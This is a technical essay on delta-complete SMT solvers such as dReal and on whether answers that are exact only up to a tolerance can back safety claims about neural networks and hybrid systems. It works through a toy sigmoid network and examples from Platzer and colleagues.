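# Is satisfiability up to a numerical tolerance good enough for AI safety claims?

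## Safety questions put to a solver, and answers up to a tolerance

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system cannot do some specified thing. It was first developed for hardware and computer programs, and in the past decade researchers have applied it to neural networks, mostly small ones that control a machine or classify an image. A proof covers every input in a stated range, usually infinitely many, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried.

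Tools called solvers search for such proofs. A solver takes a formula, here one about real numbers, and determines whether any assignment of values to its variables makes it true. If one does, the formula is satisfiable. When the formula combines arithmetic with connectives such as "and" and "or", the task is called satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. Exact SMT solvers exist for some kinds of formula, but not for many of those that arise from neural networks and physical systems. For some of these, an exact solver is impossible.

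One family of solvers uses a small positive tolerance, delta (δ), which the user sets. Such a solver either proves that a safety violation cannot occur or reports that one can occur if every constraint is loosened by δ. Defenders argue that this is enough because the models under study are already approximate. Critics answer that a tolerance can hide a real violation or make an inconclusive run look like a finding.

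### From a safety property to a violation query

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses a very small example network with three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which here range between 0 and 1. Two neurons compute f₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and f₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₃). The function max(0, ·), which replaces negative values with zero, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common activation function in the verification literature. A third neuron applies the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, to the difference f₁ − f₂. The output is y = 4σ(f₁ − f₂).

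Suppose that y drives some equipment, which is safe as long as y stays above 1. Let D be the box of allowed inputs, here the unit cube, and let m(x) = y(x) − 1 be the margin, the amount by which y exceeds 1 at input x. The safety property is that m(x) > 0 for all x in D.

A solver searches for a single satisfying assignment, so its input is the negation of the property, called the violation query, which states that some x in D has m(x) ≤ 0. If the query is satisfiable, the x that satisfies it is a counterexample, an allowed input on which the network misbehaves. If no assignment satisfies it, the answer is "unsat", and the property holds on the whole box. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this negated form as the usual one in verification. The running example in *Learning to Split* (2025) is whether some (x₁, x₂) in a small rectangle gives f(x₁,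 x₂) ≤ −0.5. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), the specification of a query language for network verifiers, defines a query as satisfiable when some input meets all of its assertions.

The margin m(x) is continuous and D is closed and bounded, so m(x) has a smallest value on D, the minimum margin m*. A violation exists exactly when m* ≤ 0. For the toy network, a reader can find m* by hand. The difference f₁ − f₂ is lowest, at −1, when x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. The output there is 4/(1 + e), about 1.0758, so m* is about 0.0758 and the property holds. Nobody can do this by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, and how well an algorithm can do it depends on the functions in the network.

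### Where exact answers run out

Networks built only from ReLUs are the easier case. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows how to efficiently translate any property of such a network into linear real arithmetic, a logic of sums, comparisons and quantifiers. That logic is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always stops with the right answer. The problem is still NP-complete, which in practice means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case. Even for ReLU networks, decidability depends on applying the network a limited number of times. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a ReLU network only four neurons wide ever reaches a forbidden region when it feeds its output back into itself, as a controller in a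 loop does, for an unlimited number of rounds.

Multiplying variables together makes the problem harder, but Alfred Tarski proved in the mid-twentieth century that statements about polynomials over the real numbers are still decidable. The general method, quantifier elimination, has a doubly exponential lower bound, meaning that its running time can grow like an exponential of an exponential. That bound applies to formulas that freely mix "for all" with "there exists", so it overstates the difficulty of a violation query, which needs only "there exists". Even so, exact algorithms for polynomials take so much computation that they can solve few practical problems of any size.

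The sigmoid involves the exponential function, and it is not known whether the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function is decidable. Tarski posed this question, and it has been open since the 1950s. Isac and colleagues proved that verifying networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh (a close relative of the sigmoid) and a less common logarithmic activation called NLReLU is decidable if and only if this theory is. One direction of their proof needs NLReLU, so networks with only sigmoids and ReLUs might conceivably be easier to verify. *Verisig* (2018) proves decidability for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions, and links the question for deeper networks to Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory. Bournez and colleagues wrote in 2026 that exact verification for smooth activations still rests on contested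 hypotheses, and they called verification with a fixed tolerance "the standard remedy".

Satisfiability is known to be undecidable for formulas that include sine and whose variables range over all the reals. Sine is zero at evenly spaced points, so a formula can use it to pick out the whole numbers and then express any polynomial equation in whole numbers. No algorithm can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Sine is hard to avoid when modeling a pendulum, a robot arm or an aircraft.

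The result concerns unbounded variables, a limit that people sometimes omit when they cite it, whereas a violation query keeps its inputs in a box. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, listed the bounded case with sine as an open question, though they thought undecidability plausible there too. They proved that the problem is undecidable even with bounded variables if the formula may contain arbitrary computable functions.

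### The delta-weakening

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) present a way around these obstacles in a companion paper, *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*. They rewrite each atom of a formula (a single equation or inequality) as an equation f(x) = 0, then loosen it to |f(x)| ≤ δ. The resulting formula is the delta-weakening of the original.

The atom in the violation query, m(x) ≤ 0, is an inequality, so we first turn it into an equation. We add a variable v that ranges from 0 to some large enough number and write m(x) + v = 0. The loosened atom is |m(x) + v| ≤ δ. Since v cannot be negative, this implies m(x) ≤ δ. Conversely, if m(x) ≤ δ, the loosened atom is satisfied by v = −m(x) when the margin m(x) is negative and by v = 0 otherwise. For a single inequality, the tolerance therefore only changes m(x) ≤ 0 to m(x) ≤ δ. The range of x stays the same because the definition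 loosens atoms but not the bounds on variables.

A solver for the relaxed problem must return one of two answers:

- unsat: the original formula has no solution;
- delta-sat: the delta-weakening has a solution.

Any solution of the original formula also solves its delta-weakening, so at least one of the two answers is always correct. Both are correct when the original has no solution but the delta-weakening does. In that case, Gao and colleagues write, "either decision can be returned." A procedure is delta-complete if it always stops and its answer is correct in this sense.

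The tolerance applies only to the delta-sat answer. An unsat answer means that the original formula has no solution, so if the formula describes a violation of a safety property, unsat amounts to a proof that the property holds.

This relaxation makes the problem decidable. If every variable has a bounded range and every function is computable, meaning that a machine can approximate its values to any accuracy, then a delta-complete procedure exists. The procedure first rescales the variables so that each runs from 0 to 1. A computable function on such a box has a computable modulus of continuity, a rule that gives how close two inputs must be for their outputs to differ by less than a chosen amount. The procedure uses this rule to lay a finite grid over the box, fine enough that moving from any point to a nearby grid point changes every function in the formula by less than δ/4. At each grid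 point it computes every function to within δ/8, and counts an atom as met if the computed value is less than δ/2 from zero. If the formula comes out true at some grid point, the procedure returns delta-sat, which is correct because the true values of the atoms counted as met are within 5δ/8 of zero there. If the formula comes out false at every grid point, the procedure returns unsat. The atoms that fail at a grid point have true values at least 3δ/8 from zero, so they are still at least δ/8 from zero at the points near it. Every point in the box is near some grid point, so none solves the original formula, and unsat is correct.

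This procedure is impractical because the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, but it shows why allowing a tolerance removes the difficulty. An approximate calculation can never confirm that a quantity is exactly zero, and exact satisfiability sometimes depends on this. The relaxed problem only requires a choice between "above zero" and "at most δ". These alternatives overlap, so a good enough approximation can always find one that is true.

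Gao and colleagues also showed that the relaxed problem is NP-complete for formulas with polynomials, exponentials and sines, which puts it in the same complexity class as exact verification of ReLU networks. Their result treats each composite function in a formula as a single item from a fixed list. This matters for deep networks, because merely evaluating functions nested over many layers can take a lot of computation.

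Bournez and colleagues use a slightly different relaxation, which makes it easier to see what is given up to make the problem decidable. The correct answer is yes if some allowed input sends the output to within δ of the bad region, and no if no allowed input sends it to within 2δ. The problem excludes networks that meet neither condition. A delta-complete procedure instead accepts every bounded formula, but for some formulas either answer counts as correct.

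### dReal

The best-known implementation of this theory is dReal, an open-source solver that takes formulas with functions such as polynomials, exponentials and trigonometric functions, and returns unsat or delta-sat. The user can set δ with the "precision" option, which defaults to 0.001 in both the older releases and the current fourth version. The documentation works through an inequality adapted from the Flyspeck project, a computer-checked proof of Kepler's conjecture about stacking spheres. The formula has two bounded variables and combines sines, cosines and an arcsine. dReal returns unsat in less than a second, and the documentation stresses that this answer is exact even though the example does not set δ.

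Solvers of this type use interval constraint propagation rather than a grid. The solver keeps a box of candidate values, with a range for each variable, and uses those ranges to compute what values each function could take. If a function must equal zero but zero is not among those values, the solver can discard the box. Often it can discard part of a box. Gao and colleagues give the example x − y² = 0, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4. When y is between 2 and 4, the left side is between −15 and −2, so the solver can discard the upper half of y's range. When it can't prune any further, the solver splits the box in two and repeats the process on each half. If it discards every box, the answer is unsat. If a box smaller than a preset width survives, the answer is delta-sat, and the solver can print that box.

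The documentation for the current version of dReal shows such a box in a sample run. The formula is sin(x) + cos(y) = z, with all three variables between 0 and 10 and δ set to 0.001. dReal returns a range less than 0.001 wide for each variable, with x near 1.2474, y near 8.9294 and z near 0.0684.

Gao and colleagues proved that, for a small enough preset width, the method is delta-complete if and only if the pruning step meets three conditions. It must never enlarge a box, never discard a true solution, and leave only boxes on which the computed range of each function still includes zero. A solver that broke the second condition could return unsat for a formula that has a solution, which would invalidate a safety claim based on that answer.

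### Three cases for the minimum margin

A violation query with the single atom m(x) ≤ 0 has a solution exactly when m* ≤ 0. Its delta-weakening, with δ still at 0.001, has one exactly when m* ≤ 0.001. Unsat is therefore a correct answer whenever m* is positive, and delta-sat is correct whenever m* is at most 0.001.

We can produce each of the resulting cases with the toy network by changing c in the requirement that its output y stay above c. The lowest output is 4/(1 + e) ≈ 1.07577, so m* ≈ 1.07577 − c.

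| Required level c | Minimum margin m* | Does an input with m(x) ≤ 0 exist? | Does an input with m(x) ≤ 0.001 exist? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | −0.0042 | yes | yes | delta-sat only |
| 1.0755 | 0.0003 | no | yes | unsat or delta-sat |
| 1.07 | 0.0058 | no | no | unsat only |

With c = 1.08 the network breaks the property, for instance at the input (0, 1, 0), so a delta-complete solver must return delta-sat. Such a solver can never certify a network whose minimum margin is zero or negative. With c = 1.07 the network is safe by more than the tolerance, so the solver must return unsat. Minimum margins above 0 and up to δ form the undetermined band, where the network is safe but the solver may return either answer.

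Two correct procedures can use this freedom to give different answers to the same query. In the middle row, c = 1.0755. The grid procedure from the decidability proof has the corner (0, 1, 0) among its points, and the margin there is about 0.00027. An error of at most δ/8 cannot push the computed value above 0.0004, which is below δ/2 = 0.0005, so the procedure reports delta-sat. Interval pruning finds from the input ranges that f₁ and f₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1 and the output is at least 1.0757. Every input therefore clears the required level, so interval pruning discards the whole box in one step and reports unsat.

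### Several conditions at once

Real properties are seldom a single inequality. If a classifier has three output scores and the first is for the correct label, it makes a mistake when either of the other scores reaches the first. Other violations require two conditions to hold together, such as low readings on two alarm channels at once.

In their paper on delta-decidability, Gao and colleagues reduce any such combination to a single number, α. They write each atom as t ≥ 0 and give it the value t. An "and" takes the minimum of the values on either side, and an "or" takes the maximum. "There exists an x in the box" becomes the maximum over the box, and "for all x" becomes the minimum. A formula made of such non-strict inequalities is true exactly when α ≥ 0, and its delta-weakening is true exactly when α ≥ −δ.

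For the violation query with one atom, m(x) ≤ 0 is rewritten as −m(x) ≥ 0, so α is the largest value of −m(x) on the box, and the minimum margin m* is −α. The definition extends to compound queries. If a violation needs only one of two conditions, with margins m₁ and m₂, the margin at x is the smaller of the two. If it needs both, the margin is the larger, because the system is safe when either condition fails to hold. For the classifier, the margin is the correct score minus the highest other score. The three cases then hold as before, with the same band from 0 to δ, as long as the formula contains the network as one composite function. If the formula instead gives each neuron its own variable and equation, the tolerance also applies to those equations, and α is a different number.

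The reduction also gives a shorter proof of decidability. A procedure can compute m* to within about δ/4, then return unsat if the result is at least δ/2 and delta-sat if it is smaller.

Gao and colleagues call a formula outside the band δ-robust, meaning that loosening it by δ does not change whether it is true. On δ-robust formulas a delta-complete solver is as good as an exact one, so delta-sat indicates a real violation. But they proved that robustness cannot always be checked beforehand. For any class of formulas whose exact truth no algorithm can decide, no algorithm can decide which formulas are δ-robust either.

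## The argument that approximate answers are enough

Gao and colleagues settled for delta-completeness partly because no algorithm can give exact answers for some of the formulas they had in mind. They also gave an engineering reason. Their main example is bounded model checking, which checks whether a system can reach an unsafe state in a fixed number of steps, n. The engineer gives each moment its own copy of the system's variables, x₀ to xₙ, and writes a formula stating that x₀ is an allowed starting state, each state follows from the one before by the system's rules, and xₙ is unsafe.

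If a solver returns unsat for this formula, no run of n steps ends in an unsafe state. If it returns delta-sat, the system is either unsafe or would become unsafe after numerical changes of at most δ. Gao and colleagues write that a system of the latter kind "can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every physical model, and every trained network, matches reality only to finite accuracy.
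2. A system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation is not safe in practice.
3. A delta-sat answer reveals exactly this kind of fragility.
4. "Unsat or delta-sat" is therefore all that a safety engineer needs.

If this is right, the undetermined band does no harm. A delta-sat result for a system with a minimum margin of 0.0003 is a warning the engineer should get, and an exact solver would not have given it.

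### Noise and finite memory

The idea predates delta-complete solvers and comes from work on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, as when a thermostat turns a heater on and off while the temperature drifts. For the usual models of such systems, no algorithm can determine in every case whether an unsafe state is reachable. Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, proposed a method that fails only on "pathological, practically uninteresting cases". According to *Approximated Symbolic Computations over Hybrid Automata* (2013), he started from the premise that real systems are always subject to noise. A noiseless variable could in principle store unlimited information in its infinitely many digits, but noise blurs the digits and leaves the variable with finite memory.

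The effect is easiest to see in a system that moves in steps, x_{i+1} = f(x_i), and stays between 0 and 1. With noise of level 0.01, the next state can be any point within 0.01 of f(x_i). If the noiseless system reaches an unsafe state after a million steps, it must repeatedly come within 0.01 of states it has already visited, because the interval has room for at most 100 points that are more than 0.01 apart. Each time, the noisy system can skip the steps in between by moving directly to the later state instead of the earlier one. After all these skips, at most 100 steps remain. So if the noisy system cannot reach an unsafe state within 100 steps, the noiseless system can never reach one.

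This suggests a procedure that checks the system at some noise level for the corresponding number of steps, then halves the noise and tries again if the noisy system is unsafe. Meanwhile, it searches longer and longer noiseless runs for a real violation. The procedure stops with the right answer unless the system is safe without noise and unsafe with any amount of it. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) calls a system robust if it is unsafe or if it stays safe under some positive level of noise, and credits Fränzle with proving that safety is decidable for robust systems in a bounded region. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012) calls the remaining systems fragile and recommends that engineers use design techniques that avoid them.

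Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, extended the idea to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In their noisy version, the contents of the tape far from the machine's head may change at any step. They studied the states that remain reachable however small the noise becomes. An algorithm can confirm that a state is outside this set by finding a noise level at which the state is unreachable, and can confirm that a state is reachable without noise by following the system until it arrives. In a robust system, the set of states reachable without noise is the same as the set that remains reachable under arbitrarily small noise, so running both searches side by side always produces an answer.

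Some ways of modeling imprecision do not have this effect. Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust undecidability of timed and hybrid systems*, left the motion unchanged and assumed that a system cannot distinguish between runs that are sufficiently similar. Two well-known problems remained undecidable. One is whether a timed automaton, a machine that changes modes according to clocks, accepts every possible timed sequence of events. The other is whether a rectangular automaton, whose variables change at rates known only to lie within fixed limits, accepts any sequence at all. Neither result contradicts the theorem about delta-complete procedures, because that theorem concerns one formula at a time with bounded variables, whereas an automaton may run for an unlimited number of steps.

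Bounds on the variables matter as much as the tolerance. For example, the statement that some real number x satisfies a·x = 1 is true unless a is exactly zero, and loosening the equation by 0.001 never changes whether it is true. Gao and colleagues used statements of this form to show that, without bounds, no algorithm can always determine the truth even of robust statements, because no algorithm can determine in general whether a computable number is exactly zero. If x must lie between −100 and 100, the question becomes whether |a| is at least 0.01, which a delta-complete procedure can handle.

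### From robust systems to robust formulas

Stefan Ratschan's *Quantified Constraints under Perturbation* (2002) applied the idea to formulas instead of systems. According to Gao and colleagues, Ratschan looked for conditions under which a formula with continuous functions is stable under small numerical changes. He later proved with Peter Franek and Piotr Zgliczynski that a certain class of equation systems is quasi-decidable, meaning that an algorithm stops on every robust case but may run forever on the others. Gao and colleagues fixed δ in advance and required the algorithm to stop on every formula.

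They call formulas outside the undetermined band δ-robust, but the definition is asymmetric. A sentence is δ-robust if it is true, or if it stays false after loosening by δ. A true violation query is δ-robust for every δ, even if the worst input breaks the property by only 10⁻¹². A false one is δ-robust only if the minimum margin m* exceeds δ. A δ-robust violation query therefore shows that the system is safe by a margin greater than δ only if the query is also false.

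An algorithm can always identify the δ-robust formulas in a decidable class, unlike in an undecidable one, because the condition for δ-robustness is itself a formula of the same kind. For a ReLU network, an exact solver can check δ-robustness by solving the violation query and then its δ-weakening.

### Proofs of robust safety

A more recent line of research drops the tolerance but still appeals to robustness. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for hybrid systems, associated mainly with the computer scientist André Platzer. Its statements describe what holds after running a program that may contain assignments, loops and differential equations. A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X can check a proof in this logic step by step. The arithmetic is exact, but no proof system can prove every true statement the logic can express.

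*Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) attributes many of the difficulties to models that leave no room for error, which it calls unrealistic because many physical systems have some noise. It shows that a related logic for games can prove every robust safety or reachability statement about differential equations of the kind it treats.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, obtained a similar result for reachability in hybrid systems by restricting the form of statements. Conclusions must use strict inequalities (x > 0), and assumptions must use weak ones (x ≥ 0). A true statement of this form contains no δ but stays true under a sufficiently small change. They proved that every true reachability statement of this form has a proof, even with no limit on how long the system runs or how often it repeats its loops. So if a system can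 robustly reach an unsafe region, there is a proof that it can.

No comparable guarantee is possible for safety with unlimited loops, even if the safety is robust. A loop can reach any whole number by repeatedly adding 1 to a counter, so a statement about all the loop's runs can express a claim about all whole numbers. A theorem of Yuri Matiyasevich implies that no proof system can prove every true claim of that sort.

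Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, proved the corresponding result for safety over a bounded time. Their systems follow polynomial differential equations from a bounded set of starting states. A system is robustly safe if it starts inside the safe set and is in the interior of that set at every later moment. This must also hold for starting points on the boundary of the starting set. Every robustly safe system can be proved robustly safe in differential dynamic logic, and an algorithm can find the proof. Platzer and Qian note that dropping the robustness condition would be very hard, because an exact version of the theorem would settle the bounded Skolem–Pisot problem, a question about whether solutions of linear differential equations ever reach zero.

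They also give a version with a tolerance. The user supplies a disturbance, which may vary over time, and the algorithm returns either a proof of robust safety or a correct report that the system is not safe under that disturbance. This resembles a delta-complete solver, but the certificate for a positive answer is stronger. The logic in both 2026 papers allows only polynomial expressions, so it cannot directly express a controller with sigmoid neurons.

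### Which parts of the model are approximate

The premise that models match reality only to finite accuracy clearly holds for a pendulum or an aircraft. An engineer may leave out friction in a joint, measure a mass to three digits, or treat a flexible wing as rigid. It makes little sense to require that such a model's predictions be exact to the twelfth decimal place.

A trained network is different because the formula given to the solver usually describes the network itself, even if the network is a poor approximation of something else, such as a radiologist's judgments. Its weights are numbers in a file, so the formula matches what the computer calculates, apart from rounding error. If the property is that a classifier never changes its label within a given box of inputs, an input in that box on which the wrong score wins by 10⁻⁶ is a real misclassification, even if the network is a poor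 model of radiologists.

Sensor noise does not justify loosening the output condition by δ, because the violation query already covers every input in the box. An engineer who worries about noisy readings can make the box larger. Loosening the output condition needs a separate reason, such as an actuator that carries out the network's command imprecisely. Such a reason often exists when a network controls machinery, but usually not when software compares two scores and acts on the larger one.

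### Whether fragile systems are unsafe

The second premise is clearly persuasive in a case like the small example network with the required level set to 1.0755. The network's lowest output is less than 0.0003 above that level, so an actuator error of 0.0003 could push the equipment past the limit, and an engineer would want to know that.

But a perturbation can enter at many places, and whether a system counts as robustly safe depends on which perturbations are allowed. In one of Platzer and Qian's examples, an object starts at rest at position 0 and accelerates away at rate 1, and the requirement is that its position never becomes negative. Any constant backward drift of size ε breaks the requirement, because the object slips back as far as −ε²/2 before the acceleration overcomes the drift. A backward drift of t/4, which starts at zero and grows with time t, does not break it. The system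 is therefore fragile under a definition that allows constant disturbances, but robustly safe under Platzer and Qian's definition. With a constant drift of 0.01, the object goes 0.00005 units of length past position 0, and whether that matters depends on what is there.

Another of their examples concerns proofs. A cart starts at 0 on a line and must stay between −2 and 2. A controller resets the cart's velocity at least every half second. If the cart is at 1 or beyond, the controller sends it back at speed 1, and it does the same if the cart is at −1 or below. If the cart is between −1 and 1, the controller may choose any velocity from −1 to 1. The cart can therefore never get past 1.5 in either direction, which leaves a comfortable margin of 0.5.

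To prove safety for an unlimited number of rounds, an engineer can show that a cart that begins a round anywhere from −2 to 2 stays in that range throughout the round. A cart that starts at −2 moves inward and never leaves the range, but its margin is zero at the first instant. The query that searches for a violation of this proof step has no solution, but its delta-weakening has one for every δ, so a delta-complete solver may return delta-sat however small the user makes δ.

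Gao and colleagues also recommend delta-complete solvers for these checks. They interpret delta-sat to mean that the proposed range fails the check or would fail it under a small numerical change. That is true for the cart, but it is not evidence of a flaw in the cart, because only the proof step lacks a margin. Platzer and Qian chose their definition of robustness partly to avoid this outcome. It allows a system to start a round on the edge of the safe set, so a proof can carry over from one round to the next.

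Cordwell and Platzer (2019), in *Towards Physical Hybrid Systems*, also complained that mathematical models are too precise, but they proposed a different relaxation. In their example, a train's speed must stay below 100, but the train accelerates until its speed is exactly 100 and then immediately brakes. It breaks the requirement only at single instants. They argue that no measurement could detect this, and worry that such counterexamples could distract engineers from real dangers. They added an operator to the logic that means "at almost every time" and ignores violations whose total duration is zero, so the train counts as safe.

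For the train, an engineer could get the same result by changing "below 100" to "at most 100". Cordwell and Platzer grant this but warn that such edits can go wrong in other models, so they put the exemption into the logic. They do not relax the controller's tests or the conditions that describe physical facts.

Here a model's imprecision is a reason to excuse a violation, whereas in the argument for delta-completeness it counts against a system that is mathematically safe. The two arguments can disagree about the same model. The train's minimum margin is zero, so a delta-complete solver must return delta-sat, and a small disturbance does push the train over the limit. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, at the model's acceleration of 1 unit per second, the speed reaches 100.1. Cordwell and Platzer also want engineers to write models with imprecision in mind, and they offer their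 operator for the glitches that remain. But knowing that a model is approximate does not tell an engineer whether to be stricter or more lenient than the model.

### What delta perturbs

The claim that delta-sat reveals fragility rests on a proposition by Gao and colleagues that the delta-weakening of a formula is satisfiable exactly when adding a constant of size at most δ to each atom can make the formula satisfiable. These constants are the "perturbations" in the argument. They change a formula, and an engineer has to ask whether any physical disturbance would change the system in the same way.

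A delta-sat result is sometimes useful to an engineer. Suppose a bounded model checking formula contains the equation x_{i+1} = f(x_i) for each step. Loosening these equations lets each state land within δ of f(x_i), which is the noise in Fränzle's argument. If the other atoms are loosened only in ways that also have a physical meaning, the engineer learns from a delta-sat result that a small disturbance at each step could lead to an unsafe state.

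Other atoms have no such counterpart. One example comes from a model of a car that brakes to a halt on a flat road and then stays parked for 100 seconds, in steps of one second. The model includes the condition that braking never makes the speed negative, which Cordwell and Platzer treat as a physical fact that no relaxation should weaken. If this condition is an atom, the weakening permits a speed of −0.001 meters per second, and over 100 steps the parked car moves back 10 centimeters. A solver may then report that the car can hit a wall 5 centimeters behind it, which brakes on a flat road never cause. If the engineer had declared the condition as a bound on the speed variable, the definition would not have weakened it, which is one sign that the result depends on how someone writes the formula.

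The constants are also independent. If a truck's load appears in one equation for acceleration and in another for braking, the weakening can treat the load as slightly lighter in the first and slightly heavier in the second, even though a real load has one mass. A delta-sat result may then describe a combination of errors that cannot occur together.

The tolerance δ can also be smaller than the model's error. Suppose a road's friction is 10 percent lower than the model assumes. The resulting error in the braking equation grows with the forces involved and may be many times larger than δ. A solver can then correctly return unsat for the model even though the car would hit the wall on that road. Widening the range of the friction variable would cover this case, but a tolerance of 0.001 on every atom would not.

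*Robust Safety of Timed Automata*, by De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, bases its relaxation on the imprecision of hardware. It widens the conditions that allow a switch by an amount Δ and lets the clocks drift by an amount ε, which correspond to imprecision that any implementation of a controller has. Gao and colleagues suggest that users set δ according to the errors they intend to tolerate, which is sound advice when a tolerance on the atomic formulas can represent those errors.

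### Why unsat does not certify robust safety

The most serious gap in the argument concerns unsat, the answer engineers most want. Suppose a network has a minimum margin of 10⁻¹² and δ is 0.001. A delta-complete solver may correctly return unsat, even though a fall of 10⁻¹² in the worst output would eliminate the margin. By the argument's own standard, this system can hardly count as safe in practice, yet the engineer receives a certificate that does not show how small the margin is.

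Interval pruning returned unsat for the example network with the required level at 1.0755, although an error of δ in the output would have broken the property. A more accurate solver is more likely to do this. An exact solver returns unsat for every system with a positive minimum margin, so it never flags a system that is safe but fragile.

The argument therefore requires more than delta-completeness provides. If a system that fails under a perturbation of size δ is unsafe in practice, then certifying practical safety requires showing that the delta-weakening of the violation query is also unsatisfiable. For a single inequality, this means showing that m* > δ, whereas an unsat result on the original query shows only that m* > 0.

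An engineer can obtain the stronger certificate by changing the query from m(x) ≤ 0 to m(x) ≤ 0.001. An unsat answer then proves that every allowed input clears the limit by more than 0.001. The solver still applies its own tolerance to the new query, so if that tolerance is also 0.001, the solver is guaranteed to return unsat only when m* exceeds 0.002. Between 0.001 and 0.002, it may return either answer. The required margin and the solver's tolerance are separate numbers, but the argument for approximate answers uses one number for both.

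Platzer and Qian's algorithm with a tolerance partly closes the gap, because a positive answer proves robust safety. But they call a system robustly safe if it stays safe under some positive disturbance, which may be far smaller than the one the user supplied. Their theorem therefore guarantees some margin at later times, but not necessarily enough for a particular machine.

### Mathematical statements

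Gao and colleagues make an exception for theorem proving. They say answers with a one-sided tolerance are not directly useful there, because "no robustness problem is involved". An inequality in a proof either holds for all the numbers in its range or it does not, and a point where it nearly fails is not a counterexample. An unsat answer is still fully useful, because it proves the theorem. After a delta-sat answer, they recommend trying again with a smaller δ, which they describe as common practice.

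If the inequality holds with a positive minimum margin, this method succeeds once δ falls below that margin. It can go on forever if the margin is zero. For example, x² + y² ≥ 2xy is true for all real numbers, but the two sides are equal whenever x = y. Its weakened negation therefore has a solution for every positive δ, so a solver may keep returning delta-sat, and the user then needs an algebraic proof.

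Some safety claims are more like theorems than descriptions of a machine. For example, the claim that a classifier gives the same label to every input in a particular box is a mathematical statement about a known function. If software only compares the classifier's scores, the size of the gap between them doesn't matter. For such a claim, a delta-sat result at a tolerance of 0.001 is a reason to try 0.0001, or to evaluate the network at the point the solver found.

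## When a tolerance can hide a real violation

Loosening the formula in a violation query cannot hide a real violation, because unsat is exact. If some allowed input breaks the property, a delta-complete solver must return delta-sat, however small the violation and however large δ. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) presents dReach, a tool built on this one-sided guarantee. It uses dReal to check hybrid systems and returns either "safe" or "δ-unsafe". The paper describes the method as allowing "bounded errors on the safe side".

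The guarantee holds only if the formula describes the real system. On the unit cube, the toy network's output never falls below 1.0758, so unsat is a correct answer to whether the output can be 1 or less. But if a sensor can deliver a reading of 1.1, the input (0, 1.1, 0) becomes possible, for which the network's output is about 0.999. The formula excludes that input, so no choice of δ would reveal the violation. Similarly, a "safe" result from dReach covers only a limited duration and number of mode changes.

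Besides bounded variables, Gao and colleagues require every function to be defined everywhere within those bounds, which rules out dividing by a quantity that can reach zero. The solver's arithmetic must also be sound, meaning that the range it computes for a function on a box must contain every value the function takes there. Computers round, so a sound solver rounds the lower end of the range down and the upper end up. With ordinary rounding, the lowest margin on a box could come out as 10⁻¹⁷ when the true value is −10⁻¹⁷, and the solver would discard a box that contains a violation. Some neural network verifiers use unsound arithmetic, so their unsat answers can be wrong.

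Where these conditions hold, a real violation goes unnoticed only because of how someone posed the question or read the answer.

### Claims that something exists

Some safety claims state that a good option exists. Let h(x, u) be the clearance, in meters, between a vehicle and the nearest obstacle if the vehicle takes action u in state x. The claim "some action u keeps h(x, u) ≥ 0" is true when the formula is satisfiable, so the engineer hopes for delta-sat. But with δ = 0.001, delta-sat proves only that some action gives h ≥ −0.001. If the best action gives h = −0.0008, every action ends in contact, yet delta-sat is a correct answer.

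This misleads anyone who relies on the safe action being there, such as the operator of the vehicle. The engineer can detect the problem by computing h for the action the solver found with sound interval arithmetic, which here gives a negative number. The engineer can also require more than the claim needs. If the formula requires h ≥ 0.002, delta-sat proves that some action gives h ≥ 0.001. This works for inequalities but not for equations. If a robot arm must reach exactly 30 degrees, the formula has no stricter version, and delta-sat can only mean that the equation holds within δ.

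Usually the claim is that for every state x in a region, some action u keeps h(x, u) ≥ 0. The violation query then looks for a state x where every action fails, so it has a "for all" inside it. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extended delta-completeness to formulas of this shape. An unsat answer to the query proves, with no tolerance, that every state in the region has a safe action. So the same claim can get an exact proof or an approximate one, depending on whether the engineer searches for a state with no safe action or for a safe action.

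Claims that a system reaches a good state, such as a car coming to a standstill, are also existence claims, and the δ-free proofs of Abou El Wafa and Platzer apply to them. One of their axioms turns safety questions into reachability questions. A motion over a bounded time and domain stays safe exactly when it reaches the time limit or leaves the domain before it leaves the safe region.

### Parameters that the solver chooses

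Engineers also use solvers to design systems such as controllers. The solver checks whether some parameter values c meet a requirement at every state x, and a delta-sat answer comes with a candidate for c. This candidate is guaranteed to meet only the weakened requirement, so at some states it may miss the real one by up to δ. A delta-sat answer therefore does not verify the design.

Even the weakened guarantee takes care to establish. The procedure of Kong and colleagues keeps a box of possible parameter values, searches for a counterexample (a state where the requirement fails), and discards parameter values that fail there. But the search is itself delta-complete, so it can return a state where the requirement actually holds. The procedure can't use that state to discard anything, and it could then report delta-sat with a box that contains no solution even of the weakened formula.

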